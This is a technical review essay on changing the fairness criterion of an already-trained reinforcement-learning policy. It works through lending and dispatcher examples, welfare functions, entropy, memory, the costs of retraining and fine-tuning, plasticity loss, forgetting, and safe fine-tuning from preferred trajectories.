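The lender with the approval-rate penalty reduced the difference in approval rates to 0.01 early on. After that, the penalty had almost no effect, and the lender behaved much as if only profit counted. Men filed four times as many applications as women and received four times as many loans per person, which can happen even when approval rates are equal. If 400 of 1,000 men and 100 of 1,000 women apply, all creditworthy, and the lender approves 80% of each group, 320 men and 80 women get loans. The share of women who received a loan in a given episode peaked at 5–7% and then fell to 1.8%, which an audit of approval rates alone would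 not have shown.

Palit and colleagues' results give mixed support to their conclusion that long-term fairness has to be measured on outcomes. When the lender's fairness term was the wealth of the poorer group, the final gap was 3,082, far larger than with no fairness term, and this time women's wealth grew about ten times as fast as men's. The learning algorithm also affected the results. A standard algorithm that does not account for the population's response ended up approving nearly everyone in most versions, and men's wealth then grew about ten times as fast as women's.

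One of the averages is also misleading. A lender that tried to raise the lower of the two approval rates finished with an average gap of only 208, but the standard deviation across the ten runs was 1,329. Ten positive gaps could not have such a low average and such a large spread, so men must have finished ahead in some runs and women in others.

The simulation keeps each person's default risk fixed and has only one lender, so its numbers aren't estimates of the effect's size in a real credit market. It does show that a lender can keep satisfying a rule while the inequality the rule was meant to prevent grows.

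### Turning a late preference into numbers

An algorithm can't optimise "be fairer to poor mothers" until the instruction is made precise, and one way to do that is to ask people to compare outcomes. In the dispatcher example, suppose GGF puts an unknown weight w on the worse-off district. If someone prefers (4, 5) to (10, 0), w must be above 5/9, or about 0.56. If the same person prefers (8, 2) to (4, 5), w must be below 0.6. These two answers place w between 5/9 and 0.6, provided that the person judges outcomes by GGF and made no mistakes, since one wrong answer can exclude the true value.

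Siddique, Sinha and Cao (2026), in *Learning Fair Policies in Multi-Objective Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use comparisons when the stakeholders' rewards are also unknown. In their method, fairness-induced preference-based learning, "teachers" compare outcomes by welfare rather than total reward. The method learns a vector reward from their answers and trains a policy to maximise a welfare function. It still found policies that balanced efficiency and equity when the teachers were short-sighted or gave noisy answers. However, the teachers were simulated, and real people may not judge outcomes by any single welfare function. People who disagree with each other would also give contradictory answers.

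Another approach infers the preference from an expert's past decisions. Blandin and Kash (2024), in *Learning Fairness from Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the expert is maximising a weighted sum such as

R = w₁ × accuracy + w₂ × demographic parity + w₃ × equal opportunity

and search for the weights. Their algorithm measures the expert's decisions on accuracy, approval rates by group and similar quantities, and compares them with those of a random classifier (a program that sorts cases into categories). It finds the weights that best separate the two, trains a new classifier to maximise the weighted sum, and repeats until it can no longer separate the expert from the classifiers it has trained. In one test, weights learned from decisions about people in Massachusetts produced classifiers for Mississippi that mostly came closer to the expert's fairness than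 classifiers that simply copied the Massachusetts decisions.

This method needs records of each person's group and of the correct decision, which a lender doesn't know for applicants it rejected. If the expert is biased, the algorithm may learn the bias. Different weights can also explain the same behaviour. For instance, if each episode is scored separately, a dispatcher that always shares could have any w above 5/9. The experts in these tests were four existing fairness algorithms making one-off decisions, so the tests provide little evidence about human experts or effects that build up over time.

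Past decisions alone would not have helped ARMMAN, because they came from the policy that the staff objected to. Jain and colleagues' method, WHIRL, therefore edits the record first. It reassigns past calls at random from the groups that should get fewer to those that should get more, then finds the rewards that make the edited record most likely. They also tried setting the rewards by hand. The reward for a low-risk mother was 0.3 whether or not she listened, which removed any benefit from calling her, while high-risk mothers kept the 0-or-1 reward. This favoured the high-risk group, but in simulation it left 388 of 597 high-risk mothers with no chance of a call, compared with 7 under WHIRL.

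Behari and colleagues had Google's Gemini Pro, a language model, write the reward function from a sentence. The average score on their scale was 0.57 under the old reward and 0.93 after the model revised its proposals using simulated results. Vague wording still caused errors. The researchers used "technically challenged" to mean mothers who relied on a husband's or family member's phone, but the model's first attempt also favoured mothers who could not read and those who took calls in the evening.

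### Could these preferences have been settled before deployment?

A critic could argue that most fairness demands are foreseeable and that developers should settle them before launch, which would also avoid revalidating the policy after a change. ARMMAN's case gives this argument some support, because the organisation had already found that its risk scores correlated strongly with health outcomes, and its staff could have discussed priorities before anyone chose the 0-or-1 reward.

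Rateike and colleagues show how a developer might do this. They choose a long-term target, such as equal distributions of credit scores in two groups, then search for a lending policy that reaches it. They model credit scores as a Markov chain, in which a person's next score depends only on their current score, their group and the lender's policy. Under certain conditions, such a chain settles into the same distribution from any starting point. Suppose there are two credit levels, and each year 30% of people at the low level move up and 10% of people at the high level move down. The share at the high level settles at 0.3/(0.3 + 0.1) = 75%. If another group has the same downward rate but only 10% of its people at the low level move up, its share settles at 50%. A policy that raises this group's upward rate to 30% eventually closes the gap.

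The approach needs enough data to estimate these rates, and the rates must stay the same unless the policy changes them. If a recession raised the second group's downward rate to 30%, its share would fall back to 50% under the same policy. The lending example also has everyone receive a decision at every step, so it doesn't account for people who stop applying, as many women did in Eutopia.

The critic is right about the general direction of many requests. Developers could guess before deployment that poor mothers might need more calls, and simulation alone exposed the problem with the hand-set rewards. A lender in Eutopia that aimed for equal wealth from the start would have avoided nearly all of the gap, at the cost of a third of its profit. But the details are harder to settle early. Palit and colleagues note that existing credit datasets record behaviour under a single approval rule,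 so they don't show how people would respond to another, and that testing a rule expected to harm a protected group on real borrowers would be unethical. Developers also can't consult future clients about their preferences.

Developers can at least decide early what to record. Jain and colleagues could investigate the complaint about risk because ARMMAN had stored each mother's education, income and phone ownership. ARMMAN does not collect information on caste or religion, so if a regulator later asked whether calls were shared fairly between castes, nobody could answer from those records.

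## Why does a policy trained on a single reward resist a new criterion?

Suppose the dispatcher's operator accepts the regulator's demand and chooses GGF weights of 2/3 and 1/3. The trained policy still sends every vehicle to the first district, and four obstacles make that hard to change. The training reward left out who received what. Training pushed the alternative actions towards zero probability. The network lacks inputs that a fair decision may depend on, and the policy had little training in the situations a fairer policy would lead to.

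### What a total leaves out

Concentrating gives the districts (10, 0) and sharing gives (4, 5), so training uses totals of 10 and 9. If sharing had given (0, 9) or (9, 0), the totals would have been the same, and training with the same random seed would have produced an identical network. The logs of states, actions and scalar rewards would also be identical, as long as the states contained no information about where the vehicles went. Yet the fairest policy is different in each case. The table calculates welfare from expected returns.

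| Sharing gives | Fairest probability of concentrating | Welfare at that probability | Welfare if always concentrating | Welfare if tossing a coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 5) | 1/11 | 4.55 | 3.33 | 4.00 |
| (0, 9) | 9/19 | 4.74 | 3.33 | 4.67 |
| (9, 0) | 1 | 3.33 | 3.33 | 3.17 |

A method that receives only the policy and the scalar rewards has identical inputs in all three cases, so it must give the same output each time, and that output can be the best one in at most one case. It also can't guarantee an improvement. For example, tossing a coin between the two actions raises welfare if sharing gives (4, 5) or (0, 9), but lowers it if sharing gives (9, 0), because the second district then gets nothing from either action and the first gets less.

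*Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) makes the same point more generally, in reply to an essay by Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton which proposed that maximising a scalar reward is enough to produce intelligence. The paper argues that an agent that has only observed its current reward "has no basis for adapting" if that reward changes significantly. An agent that observes a vector reward can learn about every component, including those that currently have little weight, and can adjust almost immediately when the weights change.

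A scalar reward can represent a weighted combination of objectives, as Silver and his co-authors pointed out, but the designer has to choose the weights before adding the numbers up. If only a total of 9 was recorded, nobody can later count the second district double, because the result would be 14 if sharing gave the two districts 4 and 5, and 18 if it gave them 0 and 9.

The argument applies only to methods that have no information beyond the single reward. If the logs also show where each vehicle went, an engineer may be able to work out each district's share afterwards. Siddique and colleagues' 2026 steering method avoids the problem by assuming that the deployed system exposes the vector reward. If it doesn't, a better algorithm alone cannot make up for the missing information.

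### How training removes the alternatives

With a single reward, some optimal policy never randomises. The dispatcher's average total is 9 + p, where p is the probability of concentrating. This is linear in p, so it is highest at one end of the range, p = 1. The same reasoning holds in larger problems, because the expected total depends linearly on how often the policy takes each action in each state.

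Training moves towards that end gradually. Suppose the network outputs a number θ and concentrates with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). The slope of the average total with respect to θ is then

d(9 + p)/dθ = p(1 − p)

The slope is always positive, so every update makes sharing less likely. It shrinks as p approaches 1, so the probability of sharing gets very small without reaching zero.

The factor p(1 − p) also multiplies the slope of any new criterion. It is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and about 0.0001 when p is 0.9999. Other things being equal, further training therefore starts about 2,500 times more slowly from the nearly deterministic policy than from the one with p at 0.5. This slowdown is separate from loss of plasticity, in which long training leaves a network less able to learn anything new.

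Reweighting the action probabilities without changing the parameters runs into a similar difficulty. The fairest policy shares ten times out of eleven, which means odds of 10 to 1. If the original policy is equally likely to share or not, the adapter has to multiply the odds of sharing by 10. If the original probability of sharing is 1 in 10,000, it has to multiply the odds by about 100,000, and if the probability is zero, no multiplier helps. *When Policies Cannot Be Retrained* (Hossain, Basher and colleagues, 2026) describes this property of its multiplicative method and regards it as a safeguard, because the method can't introduce an action that the original policy ruled out, but a fairness request may need that action.

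DQN is a partial exception because an adapter can read its scores, which were 9 for sharing and 10 for concentrating. This difference indicates that sharing lowers the total only slightly, but not whether sharing is fair.

Deterministic behaviour is a particular problem here because the fairest policy may have to randomise. *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (Bagatella, Rupf and colleagues, 2026) shows that even a very broad collection of policies can lack the randomised policy needed. The paper studies a method that learns a family of policies in advance, so that an optimal one is available for any reward specified later. In a problem with one state and two actions, the family can satisfy all of the method's requirements and still omit the policy that takes each action half the time. Similarly, for every possible scalar reward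 in the dispatcher's case, at least one of "always concentrate" and "always share" is optimal, but neither is the 1/11 mixture.

### What entropy bonuses change

Many training algorithms add a bonus for randomness. The usual measure is entropy, which for two actions is

H = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

Entropy is zero when the policy always takes the same action and highest when both actions are equally likely. If the dispatcher maximises 9 + p + τH, where τ is the weight on the bonus, its best policy is

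p = 1/(1 + e^(−1/τ))

With τ = 1, the policy shares 27% of the time. With τ = 0.1, it shares about once in 22,000 episodes, so a policy trained with an entropy bonus can still almost never choose the alternatives. The scale of the rewards matters too. Measuring returns in units a tenth as large turns the totals into 100 and 90, and τ = 1 then has the same effect as τ = 0.1 did before.

The bonus keeps sharing available regardless of who benefits. At τ = 1, the dispatcher shares 27% of the time whether sharing gives (4, 5) or (9, 0). Welfare rises from 3.33 to 3.69 with (4, 5) and falls to 3.24 with (9, 0).

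Bagatella and colleagues added an entropy term to the family of policies described above and proved a much stronger result. Given exact training and enough capacity, the family contains a policy arbitrarily close to the best one for any differentiable function of how often the policy takes each action in each state. But finding that policy still requires searching the family with some way to score fairness. An operator with one frozen policy has only one member of such a family, and even if that member has high entropy, it is only a convenient starting point.

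### Inputs that the network never had

The policy π(a|s) depends only on the state. If the regulator changes the GGF weights from 2/3 and 1/3 to 0.55 and 0.45, concentrating then scores higher than sharing when each episode counts separately. The right action changes, but the network has no input for the weights, so its output stays the same. A designer can add such an input, but only before training.

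The state also usually omits what each stakeholder has received so far. Siddique and colleagues show why this matters with an example in which one decision remains in the episode. Action a₁ gives the two stakeholders (1, 0), and a₂ gives them (0, 1). The table shows the final GGF scores for two possible histories, using weights of 2/3 and 1/3.

| Totals so far | After a₁ | After a₂ | Fairer action |
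|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 2) | (11, 2), scoring 5.00 | (10, 3), scoring 5.33 | a₂ |
| (2, 10) | (3, 10), scoring 5.33 | (2, 11), scoring 5.00 | a₁ |

The two scores always differ by w₁ − w₂, so for any GGF weights that favour the worse-off stakeholder, the fairer action reverses between the two histories even though the current state is the same. If the histories are equally common, a policy given only the state averages 5.17 whatever probabilities it uses, while one also given the totals scores 5.33 every time.

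This example measures expected welfare, because it scores each episode separately. If the returns are averaged across episodes before scoring, the policy no longer needs memory. The average totals before the last decision are (6, 6), and a coin toss brings them to (6.5, 6.5). A policy that remembers the totals and always helps the worse-off stakeholder does no better, as the 2020 lemma from Siddique and colleagues implies. But a policy without memory must randomise, because always taking a₁ gives (7, 6), which scores 6.33 rather than 6.5. Under this criterion, the collapse to a single action therefore matters more than the missing history.

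History matters more when people judge fairness during an episode as well as at its end. *Remembering to Be Fair* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2023) describes two hypothetical ways of sending 80,000 vaccines to two countries over four months. One plan sends 20,000 a month to country A for two months and then the same to country B. The other sends 10,000 a month to each. Both countries finish with 40,000, but the lower of their running totals, averaged over the four month-ends, is 15,000 under the first plan and 25,000 under the second. To keep this average high when shipments fail or demand changes, a policy needs a record of what it has already delivered. Alamdari and colleagues point out that COVAX, which distributed COVID-19 vaccines internationally, used past allocations as an input to its algorithm.

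Some states happen to contain part of this information. In one of the 2026 experiments by Siddique and colleagues, a policy manages two endangered species and the state consists of their population sizes, which show which species is currently doing worse. In another, an agent harvests four crops. The state holds its position on a grid and whether it has harvested each crop at that location, but not how much of each crop it has collected overall.

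### Little experience of fairer routes

In a problem with many steps, a fairer policy may pass through states that the base policy almost never reaches. In the crop experiment, PPO learned to maximise the total harvest and scored 700.32 on average, of which 700.15 came from its most-harvested crop. Records of this policy's behaviour contain very little about how to harvest the other three crops.

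Adding a few random actions helps with single steps but not with long detours. If the policy picks one of four directions at random 10% of the time, it has a 2.5% chance of making any particular move it would normally avoid. If reaching another crop takes five such moves in a row, the agent gets there about once in 100 million attempts. A neural network still outputs values for the states along the way, but it has to extrapolate them from states that may be quite different.

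Researchers who learn policies from fixed datasets have run into a more general form of this problem. In *Don't Change the Algorithm, Change the Data*, Yarats, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2022) observe that people usually collect such data while pursuing one task, which limits its diversity. They had an agent explore without any reward, then labelled the data with the reward for a later task. Ordinary algorithms trained on this data matched or outperformed algorithms designed for fixed datasets.

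*The Challenges of Exploration for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that engineers can relabel data from one task with new rewards and use it to learn about a broad variety of tasks. However, relabelling changes only the scores attached to recorded actions and cannot add actions that nobody recorded.

How much data on the fair action is missing depends on the original reward. In the compromise problem from Cousins and colleagues, agents that each explore for one stakeholder would rarely try the compromise, but an agent trained on the sum of the stakeholders' rewards would choose it, since its two rewards of 2/3 add up to more than 1. Training on the sum can therefore lead a policy straight to the fair action, so an engineer should check the data before assuming that it contains no examples of that action.

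Hossain and colleagues provide some evidence that an adapter can perform poorly when it relies on estimates outside the data. They trained simulated walking robots from fixed datasets and then changed the goal, for example from speed to low energy use. One method nudged each action towards what a separately trained critic rated as better. Across 12 combinations of robot dataset and goal, it beat the unmodified policy in 3 and fell more than 100 points below it in 7. Their explanation is that the critic was reliable near the data, but the nudges moved the robot away from it, and the hopping robots' episodes then ended early. These goals did not involve fairness, but a welfare critic faces the same risk when it favours actions that the base policy rarely took.

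The base policy may also lack a necessary skill. When Hossain and colleagues tested a simulated ant-like robot in mazes, neither the base policy nor any method that combined it with new guidance solved any of them.

### Do all trained policies have these problems?

Calling a trained policy rigid is too general. The four obstacles don't always occur together, and different kinds of training remove different ones.

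| Obstacle | High-entropy training | Memory, but trained on the total | Training on many tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown division of returns | Remains | Remains | Goes if the rewards weight stakeholders differently enough |
| Alternatives near zero | Mostly goes | Remains | Can remain within each task |
| Missing inputs | Remains | Some history may be available, but no preference | A task input may be available, but usually no history |
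| Narrow experience | Shrinks | Remains | Shrinks if the tasks lead to different states |

High entropy also gives a policy more experience with unusual behavior. A policy that takes each unusual action 27% of the time completes a five-step detour about once in 700 attempts, compared with once in 100 million in the earlier example.

A policy with memory may still fail to track what each stakeholder has received if that information did not affect its training reward. A recurrent neural network could track it in principle, because it carries a hidden state from one step to the next. Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, examined what such networks retain. In one of their tasks, the agent sees at the start which way a treasure lies and has to remember this while walking down a 50-step corridor. The hidden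 state came to hold more information about the variables that mattered for the reward. Information about added variables that drifted randomly and had no effect on the reward declined during training, and kept declining long after the policy had become optimal.

For a dispatcher trained on the total, past returns to each district are usually irrelevant in the same way, because they don't affect which action adds most to the total. Training would therefore do little to make a recurrent dispatcher retain them. This is an inference, since Lambrechts and colleagues did not study stakeholders' returns. The forgetting they observed was also incomplete, and with four irrelevant variables in the maze, the hidden state still held more information about those variables than about the relevant ones, because the irrelevant ones varied so much. Even a network that retained the returns would not have learned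 to favour the districts that were behind.

Recurrent networks do better when the training reward depends on fairness. Alamdari and colleagues simulated a shop that bakes one doughnut at a time and has to give it to one of five customers, who are not always at the counter. They rewarded the agent at each step for the Nash welfare of the doughnuts given out so far. A recurrent version of DQN learned to approximate the history and scored higher than some versions with an explicit memory, although the researchers' own method did best.

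Keeping exact records also takes more computation, because the five customers' totals can take almost 97 million different combinations over 100 steps. *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons* (2025) warns that keeping the full history can be computationally infeasible, and proposes giving older allocations less weight so that the memory stays bounded.

Training on many tasks can recover the division of returns, but only if the rewards weight the stakeholders differently. Suppose the dispatcher trains on the plain total and also on a reward that counts the second district double. Sharing scores 9 on the plain total and 14 on the other reward. The difference, 5, is the second district's return, so the first district's must be 4. With n stakeholders, n such rewards are enough if none is a weighted sum of the others. Training on a hundred cities with the plain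 total in each would not help, because every reward would weight the districts equally. A system trained on several objectives, rather than a single reward, can also keep several policies ready, and Hayes and colleagues note that it can switch between them without going out of operation.

Even a standard policy may be fairly flexible. In the maze experiment by Siddique and colleagues, the DQN agent had no special training, yet steering moved a fifth of the return from its most-collected resource elsewhere. A policy's choices can be more or less collapsed and its experience more or less narrow, and an engineer can check both in the action probabilities and the logs. Missing history matters mainly when people judge each episode separately or check fairness along the way.

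However much entropy, memory or variety is added to training, a policy trained only on the total reward has no information about the regulator's new weights. It would also behave the same whether sharing gave (4, 5) or (9, 0), because both total 9.

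## What does it cost to retrain or fine-tune the policy?

The most direct way to supply the missing information is to train again, recording each stakeholder's reward separately and using the new welfare function as the objective. An engineer can retrain from scratch or fine-tune the base policy. Papers on adaptation often describe both as expensive, sometimes without giving a figure.

### Six kinds of cost

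When people call retraining expensive, they usually mean that it takes a lot of computation. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) cites the computation needed for reinforcement learning on large language models as a reason for using a small test problem, but gives no figure. In *PREFINE* (Verma, Kulur and colleagues, 2026), the proposed method adapted a simulated walking robot in about 1.5 hours on one graphics processor, while two methods that learn a safe policy from recorded data took more than 10 hours on the same hardware. The paper describes the nested optimisation behind such methods as computationally infeasible, but most organisations could manage ten hours on one processor.

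Environment interaction is the number of decisions the policy has to make before it has adapted. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (Balloch, 2024) counts the steps from a change until performance settles. It excludes runs that never settled, so its averages understate the interaction needed. How long the steps take depends on the setting. In the 2020 conservation experiment by Siddique and colleagues, 3,650 steps represent ten years, which would be an obstacle at sea but not in a simulator.

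The data needed depends on the method. Verma and colleagues needed only 100 safe recordings and 20 unsafe ones for each task, but some other methods need states from the original training, which an operator may not have.

Exploration can also harm the people a live policy serves, because the policy has to try actions that may turn out badly for them. Experiments in simulators do not measure this harm.

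The engineering work needed to retrain a policy is easy to underestimate. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, Huang and colleagues listed 37 implementation details needed to reproduce PPO's results on Atari games, and Andrychowicz and colleagues trained 250,000 agents to find out which design choices matter. The survey also reports that runs differing only in their random seed had final scores up to 2,000 points apart, so one successful run is weak evidence that a training setup is reliable.

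Finally, the new policy has to be tested and approved. Suppose an auditor who can observe only outcomes wants to check the dispatcher's 1/11 mixture. The second district's return is 5 in most episodes and 0 in the rest, with a standard deviation of 1.44. Estimating its average to within 0.1 takes about 830 episodes, or more than two years at one episode a day. Regulatory approval would take additional time.

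### Retraining on a welfare function

Siddique and colleagues adapted A2C and PPO to GGF by changing the critic and the weights in the update. Let Jₖ be stakeholder k's expected return under a policy with parameters θ. As long as the ranking of stakeholders stays the same, GGF is an ordinary weighted sum, so its slope with respect to Jₖ is the weight for k's rank, written w_r(k). The chain rule then gives

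∇GGF = Σₖ w_r(k) ∇Jₖ

The standard policy-gradient formula for each stakeholder is

∇Jₖ = E[Aₖ(s, a) ∇log π(a|s)]

Here ∇ is the slope with respect to θ, and the advantage Aₖ(s, a) is how much better action a is for stakeholder k than the policy's average from state s. Substituting the second formula into the first gives the whole update:

∇GGF = E[(Σₖ w_r(k) Aₖ(s, a)) ∇log π(a|s)]

The program runs the policy and records a separate reward for each stakeholder. A critic with one output per stakeholder estimates their values. The program averages each stakeholder's estimates over the starting states, sorts the averages, and gives the largest weight to the stakeholder with the lowest. It then uses the weights to combine the stakeholders' advantages into one number and updates the policy as usual. Because the ranking uses average returns from the start, the method optimizes for the welfare of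 expected returns.

For the dispatcher, the first district averages 4 + 6p and the second 5 − 5p, where p is the probability of concentrating. When p is above 1/11, the second district is worse off, and the slope of GGF with respect to p is

2/3 × (−5) + 1/3 × 6 = −4/3

Below 1/11, the ranking reverses and the slope becomes 2/3 × 6 + 1/3 × (−5) = 7/3, so training pushes p towards 1/11 from both sides. Under the summed reward, the slope was +1 everywhere.

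DQN's network must instead predict a vector of returns for each action, and the program picks the action whose vector has the highest GGF. Siddique and colleagues acknowledge that this optimises expected GGF, which is only a lower bound on the intended objective. The resulting policy is also deterministic, so a dispatcher trained this way would always share and never reach the 1/11 mixture.

Their 2020 experiments covered three simulated problems. The first was to protect sea otters and the abalone they eat, with actions such as introducing otters or preventing poaching. Over 50 runs, the GGF versions of DQN, A2C and PPO all had a higher GGF score, a lower CV and a higher minimum population density than the originals, but their total density was lower.

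The second problem was controlling the traffic lights at an eight-lane junction, with the four directions of traffic as the stakeholders. All three GGF versions again scored higher than the originals, and GGF-PPO scored highest. GGF-DQN had done well with two species but did worse here than the methods that can randomise. The third problem, sharing bandwidth among 16 computers, has continuous actions, so only A2C and PPO were tested. Their GGF versions scored higher than the originals and had a lower CV over 20 runs.

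These experiments showed that retraining works when an engineer has the criterion, the vector reward and a simulator. The researchers used two dual-processor computers, so retraining requires little computation for problems of this size. However, they trained every policy from scratch, so the results give no evidence about fine-tuning.

### Starting from the base policy

Fine-tuning applies the same update as retraining but starts from the base policy's parameters. For the dispatcher, it is much slower than retraining, even though the base policy already has most of the skills it needs.

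The slope of GGF with respect to θ, the network's output, again contains the factor p(1 − p), which is close to zero at p = 0.9999, so learning starts slowly. If each update moves θ by a small fixed multiple of this slope, getting to p = 1/11 from p = 0.9999 takes about 690 times as many updates as from p = 0.5, roughly where a fresh network would begin. Learning from real episodes is harder still, because at p = 0.9999 the policy shares only once in 10,000 episodes on average. At one episode a day, the first example would take an average of 27 years to appear.

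Optimisers that rescale small gradients would reduce the difference, as would forcing the policy to share more often during training. A real dispatcher also has skills worth keeping, such as positioning drivers where requests will soon appear. Fine-tuning is worthwhile if it preserves those skills and the network can still learn, but there is evidence of problems with both.

### Networks that stop learning

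Loss of plasticity is a gradual decline in a network's ability to learn from new data. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* lists three mechanisms: some units output zero for every input and stop receiving updates, the parameters grow large, and the network's internal features become less varied, which leaves it fewer ways to represent anything new. These changes do not always occur together. *AltNet* (2025) describes the precise cause of the decline as unknown, and in October 2026 Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues still wrote in *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* that nobody had clearly identified the causal mechanisms.

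In *Preserving Plasticity in Continual Learning via Dynamical Isometry* (2026), an agent cycled 20 times through four miniature Atari games, with 15 million steps per game. Ordinary PPO lost its ability to learn over time, while a modified optimiser preserved it. Changing a fairness criterion once is much less demanding than switching games dozens of times, but *Policy Plasticity Matters in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that policies trained on fixed datasets can lose this ability before they are first adapted. Its remedy is to train a new, partly frozen network to imitate the old policy, then continue training that network.

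Primacy bias is a related problem in which a network overfits its earliest experience. Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues demonstrated it in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) using soft actor-critic, an algorithm that stores and reuses past experience. They let a simulated four-legged robot collect 100 data points, updated its networks 100,000 times on them, and then resumed normal training. The agent had still not recovered after almost a million new steps.

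In a second experiment, an agent performed badly because it made nine updates per step and its network overfitted. A new agent with a fresh network learned quickly when given the same stored data, so the data had been adequate. An operator with good records may therefore do better to retrain a new network on them than to fine-tune the old one, if the records contain each stakeholder's reward and enough examples of the fairer actions.

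Nikishin and colleagues' remedy was to reset some or all of the network periodically while keeping the stored data. This raised SAC's typical score across a set of simulated control tasks from 501 to 656. In *Fisher-Guided Selective Forgetting*, Falzari and Sabatelli (2025) found that resets also raised the score on the four-legged robot, from 650 to 780, but performance dropped sharply after each one. Their own method, which adds scaled noise to the parameters, reached 850 without such drops. All three approaches scored about 350 on a simulated swimmer, so the bias does not affect every task.

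Reusing stored experience makes primacy bias worse because the network trains on the oldest data most often. DQN reuses experience this way, while A2C and PPO normally discard data soon after using it, so a DQN dispatcher is probably more prone to the bias.

### Skills lost during fine-tuning

Even a network that learns readily can forget existing skills during fine-tuning. Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024) describe how this happens in *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem*. When an agent can reach some states only after mastering earlier ones, the first fine-tuning data comes only from the earlier states. Since the agent uses the same parameters in every state, each update also changes its behaviour in the later states, and no data from there corrects the damage. By the time the agent reaches those states, it has lost the ability to act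 well in them.

Researchers tested fine-tuning on a robot that had to hammer a nail, push an object, remove a bolt and push an object around a wall. The base policy could already do the last two jobs. Plain fine-tuning did no better than training from scratch. With a penalty for changing behaviour in states from the original training, the robot completed all four jobs 80% of the time. In the dungeon game NetHack, the researchers started from a policy that had learned from 115 billion recorded steps and scored about 5,000 points. Plain fine-tuning made it worse, but fine-tuning with a similar penalty raised its score to over 10,000.

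Both penalties use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. The penalty that worked on the robot compares the new and old policies in stored states. The one that worked best in NetHack compares them in the states the agent currently visits, but it failed completely on the robot because it also discouraged necessary changes.

A fairness request raises the same difficulty. If the dispatcher maximises GGF minus the KL divergence from a base policy with p = 0.9999, it still concentrates about 75% of the time. To reach the 1/11 mixture, the weight on the KL penalty has to fall from 1 to about 0.12. An engineer should apply the penalty mainly in situations where fairness does not require a different action, and so needs to know which situations those are.

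Wołczyk and colleagues write that slight changes in reward often cause this kind of forgetting, which makes their work relevant to fairness. But their experiments changed the starting point or used an imperfect copy of an expert, and none changed how rewards are shared.

### Evidence that reinforcement learning forgets little

Results with large pretrained models are more encouraging. Shenfeld and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate supplied answers. In three language-model tasks and one robot task, both methods improved performance on the new task, but reinforcement learning left the models' older abilities nearly unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning damaged them.

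The amount of forgetting closely tracked the KL divergence between the old and new models on the new task. A curve based on this divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-recognition test and 71% in the language-model experiments. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the advantage to on-policy training, in which the model learns from its own current outputs and so changes gradually. They proved that policy-gradient training finds the successful policy closest to the original when rewards are only 0 or 1 and certain other conditions hold.

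In *Simple Recipe Works*, Hu, Shim and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned large robot models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements, on one task after another. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original parameters and trains a small set of additional ones. On three main benchmarks, average success on earlier tasks fell by at most 1 percentage point, and on one it rose. Final success rates were 81%, 93% and 90%, close to the 86%, 96% and 91% from training on all tasks together.

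Removing any part of this recipe brought the forgetting back:

| Training setup | Final success rate | Loss on earlier tasks (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Large model, LoRA and reinforcement learning | 81.2% | 0.3 |
| Policy with only 12 million parameters | 13.1% | 11.4 |
| Without LoRA | 7.3% | 40.9 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 29.9% | 78.7 |

These settings differ from a change of fairness criterion in several ways. The robot can learn a new response without changing the old one because each task comes with a different instruction, whereas the dispatcher receives the same state before and after the regulator's decision and must respond to it differently. Shenfeld and colleagues' theorem concerns tasks with many equally successful solutions, from which training selects the nearest, but only the 1/11 mixture maximises the dispatcher's welfare. Many deployed policies are also closer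 in size to the 12-million-parameter network than to a robot model with billions of parameters. Shenfeld and colleagues did not study algorithms such as DQN that learn online from older stored data.

Hu and colleagues point out that on-policy training cannot suddenly give a high probability to an action whose probability is near zero. This protects old skills, but it also makes the dispatcher slow to start sharing. An engineer can avoid the delay by supplying examples of sharing and training the policy to imitate them. This training raises log(1 − p), whose slope with respect to θ is −p, which is close to its maximum size at p = 0.9999. The dispatcher changes quickly, but Shenfeld and colleagues' results suggest that it may lose more of its other skills.

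### Fine-tuning from preferred trajectories

PREFINE, the method by Verma and colleagues, combines imitation with comparisons. It is designed to make a trained policy safer without further interaction with the environment. A trajectory is the record of states and actions in one episode, and the engineer sorts trajectories into safe and unsafe ones. For each state s and action a⁺ in a safe trajectory, the program samples an alternative action a⁻ from the current policy π and compares both with the base policy π₀:

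Δ = log[π(a⁺|s)/π₀(a⁺|s)] − log[π(a⁻|s)/π₀(a⁻|s)]

Training minimises −log σ(βΔ) − c log π(a⁺|s), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). The first term raises the probability of the safe action a⁺ relative to the alternative a⁻, and β sets how sharply. The second term, with weight c, trains the policy to imitate the safe trajectory. For unsafe trajectories, the recorded action serves as a⁻, the sampled action serves as a⁺, and there is no imitation term.

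On 12 simulated control tasks, Verma and colleagues compared PREFINE with imitation of the safe trajectories, preference learning without the imitation term (PPL), and two methods that learn from recorded data, SafeDICE and CPQ. The table shows results averaged over the tasks, three safety limits and five random seeds. A safety cost below 1 counts as safe.

| Method | Average reward | Average safety cost | Safe tasks out of 12 |
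|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 0.87 | 5.65 | 0 |
| Imitation | 0.57 | 2.14 | 6 |
| PPL | 0.44 | 0.96 | 7 |
| SafeDICE | 0.54 | 0.69 | 10 |
| CPQ | 0.15 | 0.59 | 10 |
| PREFINE | 0.65 | 0.36 | 11 |

The paper reports 60–92% fewer violations and catastrophic failures. PREFINE had the best overall balance, but the claim that it retains expert-level performance is too strong, because reward fell on 11 of the 12 tasks, by about a quarter on average. One task also remained unsafe. Without the imitation term, reward collapsed within the first 10,000 training steps.

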